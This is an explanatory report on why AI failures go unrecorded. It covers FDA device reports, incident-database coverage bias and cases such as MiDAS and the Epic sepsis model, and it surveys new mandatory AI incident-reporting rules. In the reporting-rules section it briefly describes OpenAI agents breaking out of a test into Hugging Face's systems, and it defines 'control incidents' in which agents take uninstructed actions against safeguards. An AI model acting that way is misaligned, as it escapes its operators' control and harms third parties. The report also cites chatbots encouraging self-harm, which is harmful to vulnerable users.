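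Reports about a product can be compared before and after it gains AI. In 2021 a unit of Johnson & Johnson announced that it had added machine learning to a navigation system for sinus surgery. In roughly the system's first three years, when it had no AI, the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about it, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Even a large increase after 2021 would not show that AI had made the system worse, since surgeons might also have used it more or become more willing to report problems.

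### Why gradual failures don't register as malfunctions

Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from one case whether the device malfunctioned, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. If 100 patients get that score and only 30 have the disease, the device's estimates are clearly too high. But MAUDE collects reports about individual events, and no single case would reveal the problem.

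Several of the best-known types of AI failure have this property. For example, if a program that marks possible tumours on scans found 90 of every 100 in the manufacturer's tests, a hospital that scans 50 patients with tumours a year should expect it to miss about five of them.

The program might get worse over time, which engineers call drift. Suppose the hospital replaces its scanners and the new images look slightly different, so the program now finds only 80 of every 100 tumours. Misses rise from five a year to ten. If ten radiologists share the work, each now sees one miss a year instead of one every two years, and each miss looks like those the manufacturer said to expect.

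The program might also work less well for a new population. A second hospital, with older patients than those in the manufacturer's tests, might get 80 out of 100 from the first day. Its staff would see no decline, because the program had never performed better there.

Or the program might do worse for one group of patients. Suppose it finds 92 of every 100 tumours in most patients but only 72 of every 100 in a group that makes up a tenth of the cases. Its overall rate is still the advertised 90 of every 100. At the first hospital, the difference would mean about one extra missed tumour a year in that group.

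A missed tumour can do serious harm, so someone could report each one, as HeartFlow does with possible missed diagnoses. In the case of drift, MAUDE would then receive ten reports a year instead of five. But without the number of scans, readers could not tell whether the program was missing a larger share of tumours or the hospital was doing more scans.

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites two such failures. In one, a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration produced more false alarms over time. In the other, an algorithm used patients' healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Researchers identified both problems by analysing data from many patients together.

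A device can also fail by being useless. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage program that emergency doctors find unhelpful and ignore. Nobody would report the failure, since unhelpfulness isn't normally a reportable event.

They suggest that manufacturers file quarterly updates on any significant changes to a device's training data or conditions of use, along with checks on its performance. This would record some causes of drift. But they acknowledge that a manufacturer may not know that a hospital's mix of patients has changed.

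### Devices with no reports at all

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) started from the devices instead of the reports, searching MAUDE by device and manufacturer name for each of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024. They also collected the safety notices that manufacturers issue in Europe when they correct a problem, using regulators' websites in 18 countries, and searched those for the same devices. They then checked which devices manufacturers had recalled in the United States. A recall can be anything from a software update to removal from the market.

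| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (2.7%) |

So 91% of the devices had no matched report or notice, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers had recalled. At least those 22 had problems despite their empty records.

The 22 manufacturers may not have broken the rules, because a company can find a fault in its own tests before it affects anyone, and some faults are too minor to report. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons for 113 recalls of AI devices, which range from a missing precautionary statement to software that could bring up another patient's scan. Knowing which of these reasons applied to the 22 devices would show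 how many reports should have existed.

Devices with a report or notice were about ten times as likely to be recalled as devices without one. This ratio doesn't show how well reports predict recalls, because some of the difference comes from how the study counted reports and notices. Ren and colleagues included any report or notice up to August 2024, apparently whether it came before or after the recall, and a European notice may announce the same correction as an American recall.

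The study mainly examined whether devices with weaker clinical evidence were recalled more often. Manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those with this information missing. After adjustment for other characteristics, missing information was associated with 1.39 times the recall risk, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

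The type of product made a clearer difference. Manufacturers had recalled 12% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2% of stand-alone software. Hardware adds parts that can break, and a cracked probe is easier to notice than a slightly worse prediction. But most of the recalls Lin and colleagues examined were for software problems, so broken parts can't fully explain the difference.

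### Bad matching, little use, safety or unnoticed failure

There are several possible reasons why 826 devices had no matched report. The search may have missed reports that exist. Hospitals may rarely use the devices. The devices may be safe, or they may be failing without anyone noticing or reporting it.

Bad matching of reports to devices probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because two different search methods gave similar results. Lin and colleagues searched MAUDE by FDA submission number and found reports for 36 of 691 devices (5.2%). Ren and colleagues searched by name and found reports for 52 of 903 (5.8%). The proportion of recalled devices with no MAUDE report was also similar, at 26 of 40 in one study and 29 of 43 in the other. Both studies used the FDA's list, so many of the devices are the same, but the two methods miss different reports. A name search misses devices that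 have changed their names and a number search misses reports that omit the number, so only reports with neither a usable name nor a usable number would escape both.

Matching reports and recalls to devices is a serious problem for finer comparisons. Hardian Health found no reports or recalls for 244 stand-alone AI devices, including all 83 in a category of software that alerts radiologists to urgent scans, but Babic and colleagues' older data contain two reports in that category. Counts of recalled devices also differ. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study that found recalls for 60 of 950 devices up to November 2024, while Ren and colleagues found recalls for 43 of 903 devices up to three months earlier. The 47 extra devices and three extra months are unlikely to explain the 17 additional recalled devices.

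*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a British team's protocol for examining the reports themselves in American, British and Australian records, with the aim of finishing by August 2024. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties of that search but gives no counts of events. Regulators' databases mostly don't label devices as AI, and product names vary between countries and over time. Automated text analysis wasn't accurate enough, so the team had to screen reports by hand and work from samples. They also doubted whether some devices on the FDA's list belonged there, so some of the 826 may not be AI devices in any meaningful sense.

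Researchers could search by hand for reports on a random sample of the 826 devices, using every name and number each device has had, to see how many reports the automatic searches missed. The 22 recalled devices would be a good place to start.

Many devices could lack reports because they are rarely used. FDA authorisation allows a company to sell a device, but doesn't mean that anyone uses it. Hardian Health thinks this explanation unlikely, given how quickly American radiologists have adopted AI. But radiologists could use AI often and still rely on a few dozen popular products, leaving hundreds with almost no customers. Newer devices have also had less time to accumulate reports. Lin and colleagues found reports for 2.0% of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards and 7.1% of earlier ones.

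The number of scans or patients each device has processed would go much of the way to showing whether some devices have no reports simply because nobody uses them. Software manufacturers could often supply this number from their logs. Even a list of which hospitals use which products would help. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, encourages departments to tell the college when they deploy a new device.

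It would also help to know how many reports similar products without AI receive. More than three-quarters of the devices Ren and colleagues studied were for radiology, and nearly three-quarters were stand-alone software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* showed that software received few reports even before most of these devices existed. If 91% of ordinary imaging software also had no reports, the lack of reports would have more to do with software than with AI.

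A lack of reports in MAUDE is weak evidence that a device is safe, even if hospitals use it. The median reporting fraction in the drug studies was 6%. If each reportable event had that chance of reaching MAUDE, a device that had caused ten such events would still have a 54% chance of having no reports.

You can't tell how many people a device has harmed by counting its errors, because a doctor may catch an error, or it may make no difference to treatment. Hardian Health argues that reports ought to exist because a program with 95% accuracy must be wrong 5% of the time, but some of those errors may be harmless. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a language model that advised staff at 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations made it into the final notes. Yet a later trial with 9,691 patients found no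 significant difference in how often treatment failed within 14 days, and no serious harm that investigators attributed to the model. The trial could have missed rare or slow harms.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that no existing evidence supports a general estimate of how often medical AI harms patients. Kale and colleagues expected reporting to be especially poor for indirect harms. For example, a wrong score may delay a test, which may allow a disease to progress, and the patient may not be visibly worse until months after the score.

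Hardian Health, a consultancy, thinks there are few reports because people don't report the errors they see. It bets that any radiologist who uses AI has seen it make a mistake and that few have told the FDA. This is plausible, but it is based on impressions rather than a survey. A simpler reporting form might get more of these errors reported, but it wouldn't help with errors that nobody notices.

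Hospitals' own incident systems could help show whether staff are missing AI failures or noticing them without telling the regulator. In draft guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists advised staff to report AI incidents to the British regulator or through the hospital's incident software, whether or not the vendor was involved. Researchers could compare those records with an audit of scans that an AI program had read. Suppose they rechecked a sample and found 20 serious errors. If the hospital's log contained 15 of them but the regulator had received no reports, staff would be noticing failures that were not reported outside the hospital, as happened with American hospital equipment in 1984. If the log contained none either, the failures would be going unnoticed, and a stricter duty to report would achieve very little.

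## Checking which AI failures a database leaves out

A reader can check an AI incident database for coverage bias in two steps. The first is to compare the makeup of its entries with the makeup of the AI that people use, which shows where entries are suspiciously scarce. This comparison covers the whole database, but it doesn't distinguish rare failures from unrecorded ones. The second step is to look up failures that an audit, a court or an inquiry has established, and note how many years passed between the first harm and the first entry. These lookups show what kept each failure out of the database, though only for a handful of cases.

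### What the entries are about

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker in which a language model has sorted 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by cause, purpose and harm. The Initiative's *Incident Overview* classes about half of the incidents as intentional, so they are not failures in the ordinary sense. It lists making deepfake videos as the most common purpose of the systems involved. The Initiative also reports that systems generating images, voices or video now account for around half of all reported incidents.

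When a criminal clones a voice to defraud someone's parents, the software is working as designed. Excluding such entries first gives a clearer picture of how AI fails, because a wave of deepfake scams shrinks every other category's share. In the tracker, the share of incidents attributed to incapable or unreliable AI fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and manipulation rose. The fall could mean that AI became more reliable, or only that scams increased.

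Atherton grouped the 148 entries added from May through July 2026 by theme, which gives a more recent picture.

| Theme | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
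| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power and automated institutional decisions | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Most failures of credit scores, benefit checks and hiring tools would belong in the last two groups, which together hold 13 entries, or 9%. Some of those 13 cover other problems, including an alleged military targeting error, mistaken bans on a chat platform and alleged price coordination between petrol stations.

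The MIT tracker suggests a larger share, classing 26% of incidents as high risk under the EU's AI Act, a category that includes hiring, credit scoring and much of policing. But this is one of the tracker's less reliable figures. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight language models rated the same ten incidents. The experts agreed only moderately with each other about the legal risk level. Until the researchers clarified the instructions, four of the eight models agreed with the experts' joint answers less than chance would predict.

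A few large companies account for many of the entries. *From Incidents to Insights* analysed the 962 incidents in the AIID in March 2025 and found that 16 big technology companies had developed or deployed the AI in 35% of them. Among deployers, Tesla had the most entries in May 2024, with 39, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28, according to Agarwal and Nene. No bank, insurer, hospital or government agency was in the top seven. But this ranking favours companies that run one product for millions of people. If a thousand banks had one entry each, no bank would make the list, even though banks would dominate the database.

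The company behind an embedded system is also harder to identify. Richards and colleagues have a category for people who encounter an AI system only because they are doing something else, such as applying for a job. The developer was unknown in 32% of the incidents that harmed such people and was a third party in another 25%.

AIAAIC is the better source for countries and sectors, because the AIID has no field for either. Agarwal and Nene counted 424 of AIAAIC's 905 entries (47%) for the United States alone, 59 for Britain, 53 for China and 21 for India. The largest sector was media, entertainment, sports and the arts, with 21%, followed by cars with 9.5%. Banking and financial services had 4.4%. Neither health nor welfare was among the top seven, so neither label can have had more than 35 entries on its own. Either sector may appear in more entries, because the count seems to treat combined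 labels as separate categories.

Harms that build up gradually barely appear in incident databases. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* had no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year. The tracker's severity scale can't make up for this because it rates one incident at a time. As the initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges, the scale therefore misses harms spread across many events, such as job losses.

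Changes in the mix of entries can reflect journalists' interests or editors' workloads. The OECD's study of 14 themes in AIM found that some took up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, found that reports about robots in the AIID fell sharply after 2018 while reports about self-driving cars kept growing. They attribute a dip in 2022 to the database's data collection, not to a fall in incidents.

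What one editor chooses to search for can also change the mix of entries. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. After reading about manipulated videos in its election, Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards. He warns that these entries don't measure how often such harms occur there. They do show that published reports about a small country can go unrecorded until someone looks for them, and the same may be true of local reports about benefits offices.

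### What to compare the entries with

The comparison also needs a list of AI systems in use, ideally with the number of decisions each one makes. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) mentions public-sector registers in the European Union, Amsterdam, Helsinki and Chile. US federal agencies also publish inventories of their AI. A reader can sort the entries in a register and in the database by purpose, then look for purposes that are common in the register but nearly absent from the database.

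Registers cover governments, so they miss AI used by lenders, landlords, insurers and private employers. A federal inventory also misses the systems that states and cities run. Agencies may not know what AI they have, in which case they can't be relied on to register it. In Vice's *How a Discriminatory Algorithm Wrongly Accused Thousands of Families of Fraud* (2021), Marlies van Eck, who studies automated decisions in Dutch government, describes struggling to find anyone who could explain a given system. She adds that when an agency buys software, possibly nobody there knows how it works.

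A list of systems can also mislead if it doesn't show how much each system is used. A fraud-scoring system that checks every benefit claim in a country and a trial chatbot on a library's website would each get one line.

Even with perfect figures on use, entries per use depend on both the harm per use and the reporting fraction. Suppose, with invented figures, that government chatbots hold 10 million conversations in a year and benefit scores are used in 30 million decisions. The database has 20 entries about the chatbots and two about the scores. That is two entries per million conversations and one per 15 million decisions, so the chatbots' rate is 30 times as high. The chatbots might cause 30 times as much harm per use, or their failures might be 30 times as likely to reach the database. Three times the harm and ten times the reporting would give the same result. The comparison shows where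 failures may be missing, but other evidence is needed to show that they exist.

### How to look up known failures

The check should start with a list of failures drawn from outside the databases, such as from audit office reports, court judgments, parliamentary inquiries, and studies that compare a system's output with what later happened. It is best to finish the list before opening any database, so that easily found cases don't crowd out the others. Each search should try the names of the system, the vendor and the organisation that used it, since a news story may give only one of them.

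Three dates matter for each failure: the first known harm, the first public report and the first database entry. The time from harm to report includes noticing the failure, working out its cause and disclosing it. The time from report to entry is the delay in adding the failure to the database.

Entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) give the date of the incident, not the date when editors added the entry. The entry's number is a better guide to when it was added. The database held slightly fewer than 100 incidents when it opened to the public in November 2020, and its *AI Incident Roundup for September 2022* (2022) lists number 339 as new. Editors therefore probably added entries numbered between 100 and 339 during those two years.

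Four failures are good to look up first because investigators have documented them thoroughly: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a fraud detection system in Michigan, a sepsis warning used in American hospitals, and an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The AIID has an entry for each, although some took years to appear.

### Benefit systems that accused thousands of people

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag parents claiming childcare benefits as possible fraudsters. The algorithm treated a second nationality as a sign of risk. According to Vice, 26,000 innocent families were accused. Even a forgotten signature could lead to a demand to repay every benefit received, which for some families came to tens of thousands of euros.

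Attribution and disclosure were the filters that held this case back. The families knew at once that something was wrong, because the authority was demanding money they didn't owe, but they couldn't see the algorithm. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says the scandal became public in 2018, and describes officials obstructing legal challenges and ignoring people who raised the alarm. Journalists, parliamentary hearings and an investigation by the data protection authority gradually established the software's role.

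The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the government promised each family €30,000. The earliest article in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* is from the same year, so the entry appeared about eight years after the accusations began. The entry's incident date is September 2018, so a researcher who plotted incidents by date would place five years of earlier harm in that one month. Two of the entry's six articles are about a different algorithm, which the city of Rotterdam used to investigate people on welfare.

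Michigan began using a system called MiDAS for unemployment benefits in October 2013. MiDAS compared what claimants and their employers had told the state. When the two accounts didn't match, it could issue a finding of fraud with no human involved. Steve Gray, who directed a law school clinic for unemployed people, noticed the surge in cases and called it "robo-fraud". Michigan Public (2015) reported that the state had made more than 26,000 findings of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the amount supposedly overpaid.

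A state review of 22,427 fraud findings later showed that 93% were wrong, as The Guardian's *Michigan unemployment agency made 20,000 false fraud accusations* (2016) reported. A fuller review of 40,195 cases that MiDAS had decided alone found that 85% were wrong, or about 34,000 false findings, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*. The state stopped the fully automated decisions in September 2015 and apologised in 2017. A court approved a $20 million settlement in 2023, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Court OKs $20M settlement in unemployment false fraud suit* (2023).

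By the summer of 2015, people had noticed the MiDAS failure, blamed the software and told journalists. The AI Incident Database (2022) mentioned the case in its October 2022 roundup, so editors had added it that autumn or very shortly before, nine years after the first harm. The AIID didn't exist for most of that time, but it had been open for almost two years by then, and the case had appeared in the Guardian and reached Michigan's highest court. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 373* now collects 14 articles about MiDAS from 2016 to 2025. A less famous system with the same fault could easily have taken longer to be added.

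Together, the two systems wrongly accused about 60,000 people or families, but they appear as two entries. A car crash that injures one driver can also be an entry.

### Scores whose errors nobody could see

Epic, which sells medical records software, offers hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Wong and colleagues tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, and published the results in June 2021. The model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't about 63% of the time, compared with the 76–83% Epic had advertised, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

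Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), as The Verge Today reported. When the model raised an alert, the patient had a 12% chance of developing sepsis, so there were about seven false alarms for every correct one.

These failures were left out because they were hard to detect. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain about sepsis afterwards but often not while it is developing. A missing alert is also easy to overlook because nothing appears on the screen. The errors became clear only when the researchers compared thousands of the tool's scores with the patients' outcomes.

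The number of people the model harmed is much harder to estimate. Doctors still recognised and promptly treated about two-thirds of the cases it missed, which leaves roughly 570 that neither the model nor the staff caught in time. Many of those patients would have fared no better in a hospital without the model. Under the AIID's but-for test, harm would be attributable to AI only where staff relied on the absence of an alert, or where false alarms distracted them from someone who was ill. The study didn't count either kind of case.

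The AI Incident Database's *Incident 123* names the University of Michigan's hospital as the deployer of Epic's sepsis model. But Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that more than half of American hospitals use the model, and that it does worse at those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Ranking hospitals by AI incidents would therefore penalise Michigan's hospital for checking how well the model worked.

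Epic responded that customers could adjust the model to their own practice. A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital found that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when researchers counted every prediction made during a hospital stay. But the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) warns that the model may partly be detecting doctors' suspicions, in which case some of its correct predictions come too late to help.

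The fault in the algorithm for selecting patients was even harder to see. The algorithm judged patients' needs by their healthcare spending and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Science* in October 2019, using a hospital's scores from 2013 to 2015 and patients' medical records. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

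No patient could have discovered this bias alone, because a person who isn't offered a place on a programme may never know it exists. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed it too, because the score predicted costs reasonably well. The developer later worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Both hospital failures entered the AIID through studies of large groups rather than stories about particular patients. Editors now often file such studies as issues, so a researcher who searches only the incidents could miss the next failure of this kind.

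A recent Dutch case went unnoticed for a different reason. The probation service suspended OXREC, a tool that predicts whether suspects and offenders will commit further crimes, after an official investigation found errors in its formulas and data. The OECD's *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm* (2026) describes the scores as inaccurate and discriminatory, and traces the problem to 2018. The errors made the tool underestimate risk. A suspect whose score is too low has no reason to complain, and a victim of a later crime is unlikely to learn that a score played any part in the offender's release.

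Hiring software can enter a database much faster once someone makes a public accusation. The AIID's entry on claims that Eightfold, a recruitment software company, secretly scored job applicants has an incident date of 20 January 2026, and editors added it by the end of July. The date apparently marks the accusation, not the first time an applicant was scored. If the scoring was secret, applicants could have missed out on jobs because of it for years without suspecting anything.

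### Why these delays understate the problem

The table brings together the cases with known dates for all three events.

| Failure | First known harm | First public report | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 | 2018 | AIID, 2021 or 2022 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | By July 2015 | AIID, around September 2022 |
| Epic sepsis model | 2018 or earlier | June 2021 | AIID, between August 2021 and September 2022 |
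| OXREC | 2018 | February 2026 or earlier | AIM, dated February 2026 |

Someone eventually found every one of these failures. Persistent journalists investigated the Dutch scandal, a legal clinic saw many MiDAS claimants, and researchers studying the sepsis model had access to a hospital's records. A failure without people in such positions could continue indefinitely, and its delay would never appear in a table like this one.

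The same problem affects recent years more than earlier ones. If a typical hidden failure takes eight years to reach a database, one that began in 2022 won't appear until 2030. A graph of such failures by starting year would fall towards the present even if they were becoming more common.

Finding every case in the lookups is also weak evidence of good coverage. The AIID has all four of the original cases, but they are among the best-known algorithmic failures. Even if they had been a random sample, finding all four would be compatible with a database that contained only about half of such failures. OXREC and Eightfold add no evidence because they came from the databases. A more demanding test would use obscure cases, such as a hundred ombudsman decisions about automated letters.

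### Visibility matters more than conversation

Two kinds of embedded system have plenty of entries in incident databases, so the databases don't simply record chatbots well and embedded systems badly. One is driver assistance. Richards and colleagues counted 41 Tesla crashes among the AIID's incidents, and Chen and colleagues found a distinct cluster of reports about self-driving vehicles in every period they examined. Crashes are hard to overlook, and manufacturers must report some of them to an American regulator.

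The other is police use of AI. Richards and colleagues looked at incidents in which a government body used a system from a known outside developer and harmed the public. A third of these incidents involved the police. People wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match know something went wrong, and their lawyers can demand to see the evidence. In Detroit, three false arrests and a successful lawsuit led the police to change how they use the technology. A false match that leads only to a few questions on a doorstep probably leaves much less of a record.

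Richards and colleagues caution that a small team of editors submitted many of the police reports, so some of this coverage reflects the editors' interests. Even here, incidents can take years to appear in the database. One entry added between May and July 2026 concerns a Maryland woman's wrongful arrest in June 2021.

Incident databases often miss chatbot failures that happen in private conversations. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in the United States in which someone sought support over suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged the act or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were about individual people, and the others were safety tests or stories that combined many cases.

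They estimate that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's data on its own users and models to every chatbot. An inadequate reply also doesn't always injure someone. But the estimates would have to be too high by a factor of hundreds of thousands for 12 entries to be close to complete. The number of entries also rose sixfold while the estimated number of conversations rose by about two-thirds, so the entries exaggerate the trend.

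Deaths are an exception, because a grieving family may find the messages and sue. These cases involve the same product as the private conversations that nobody hears about, but someone other than the user sees the exchange and has a reason to make it public. A reader checking a database should therefore ask who would notice each kind of failure, what evidence they would have and whom they would tell, instead of sorting systems into chatbots and everything else.

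### Objections to the claim of coverage bias

One objection is that these databases were built for uses other than counting, and those uses don't require a representative sample. McGregor wanted engineers to learn from past failures, and a single well-described case can teach them something even if the database misses many others. Richards and colleagues suggest also using the databases to study how companies, victims and lawmakers respond when AI goes wrong.

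But people do use the entries to describe trends. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have both used its tracker this way. Gaps and delays also limit what anyone can learn. Michigan stopped its automated fraud findings in 2015, three years before the Dutch scandal became public. A prompt record of Michigan's failure could have warned other governments, though nothing suggests that Dutch officials would have looked for one.

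What people can learn from a database also depends on what companies disclose, and they have disclosed very little. Since the AIID began collecting responses from developers and deployers in 2023, it has tagged 163 reports as responses. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these didn't meet the database's own definition, which requires a public, official response from the organisation responsible.

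Visible systems may have more entries because they do more harm. A driver-assistance failure can kill someone in seconds, while many errors in hidden scores are trivial or get corrected. But coverage can be biased even if visible systems are more harmful. Suppose driver assistance caused 1,000 injuries and 500 reached a database, while benefit scores caused 200 serious losses and only one was recorded. Driver assistance would have caused five times as many harms, but the database would show 500 times as many.

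The lookups show that hidden systems can cause harm on a very large scale, but not how common such systems are, because MiDAS and the Dutch tax authority are not a random sample.

A third objection is that databases also contain events that AI didn't cause. Agarwal and Nene give examples from AIAAIC, including smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft one, neither of which resulted from an AI system's output. The OECD's AIM entry on the sepsis model, *Epic Sepsis Prediction Algorithm Fails to Accurately Detect Deadly Infections in Hospitals* (2021), includes an automated explanation that the article documents realised harm, but the study measured the model's accuracy, not injuries to patients. An AIID entry about fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey school has 21 reports tagged as responses, but the police never recovered any images.

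Even when the harm is certain, it can be hard to tell how much of it AI caused. Amnesty International lists harsh rules, rigid interpretation of the law and ruthless debt recovery among the causes of the Dutch scandal, and a strict official with a paper file could have done some of the same damage. MiDAS mostly compared two sets of records, which some people wouldn't call AI. A researcher with a narrow definition of AI failure might reasonably exclude both cases.

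Some entries are false or doubtful, which is a good reason to read them before counting them. They don't offset the missing entries, because the two errors tend to affect different kinds of failure. An event has to attract attention before it can be wrongly recorded as an AI failure, so many of the mistaken entries are probably about things journalists already cover. Suppose a database has 100 entries on visible systems, 20 of them mistaken, and one correct entry on hidden systems where there should be 50. Removing the mistakes would leave 80 entries on visible systems, but 49 failures of hidden systems would still be missing.

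## What mandatory reporting of AI incidents covers

Governments have begun to require companies to report AI incidents, which could reveal failures that no journalist has heard about. Most of the new rules apply to frontier models (the largest and most capable general-purpose models), so they would not cover a lender's faulty credit score. The most developed scheme for embedded AI is a 2021 American order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance.

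The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Who sees the report | Status | Would a slow embedded failure qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm, major disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | National authorities | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Possibly, if it breaches people's rights |
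| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | In force | Rarely |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's emergency office | In force | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Incidents linked to critical harms | A state agency | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No |
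| White House process | Developers of advanced models | Breaches, hacks and other incidents | Federal officials | Under design | Unlikely |
| US crash-reporting order | 106 named companies | Certain crashes with the system in use | The regulator and, with some redactions, the public | In force | Only if it leads to crashes |

### Rules for AI in general

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to covering embedded systems of every kind. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a credit score that discriminates by nationality could qualify even if it injured nobody. Scoring errors that lead lenders to wrongly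 refuse loans more or less at random might not qualify.

The provider must report an incident once it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In most cases, it must report within 15 days of learning about the incident. A provider that never compares the system's scores with what happened to people may never establish either. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Risks Count?* that these reports go to the authorities and not to the public, so incident databases may gain nothing from them.

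An amendment to the Act also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 55 already applies, but only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A credit model trained on a bank's loan records would fall far below that threshold. A benefits office might use software built on one of the large models, but the model's provider would have to hear about a failure from the office or its software supplier before it could report it.

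California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps the reports confidential. The definition of such an incident is narrow, and losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. This excluded one of the most prominent AI incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the incident didn't have to be reported under the law. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

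New York's RAISE Act also defines the models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a model's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it would indicate risk better. They add that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't easily observe failures on other people's computers. They therefore want businesses throughout the supply chain to report incidents. This would also suit embedded AI, since the hospital or benefits office that uses a score can often see the consequences better than the developer can.

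The White House process is newer and less settled. In October 2026 its AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it appointed an official to design the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards. The guidance covers near misses and incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A bad credit score is not a control incident, because the system that produced it was doing the task the lender installed it to do.

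### Crash reports for automated driving and driver assistance

The American crash order covers driver assistance and automated driving systems. Driver assistance systems can steer and control speed together, but the driver must pay attention throughout. Automated driving systems can do all of the driving, at least in some conditions. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, names the carmakers, equipment makers and fleet operators that must report crashes. Individual drivers don't have to report them.

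Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash did one of the following:

- killed someone or sent someone to hospital
- set off an airbag
- involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- left a vehicle needing a tow, if the system was automated driving.

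The company must report the crash within five days of receiving notice of it. It must also file monthly reports on many lesser crashes involving automated driving, such as those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

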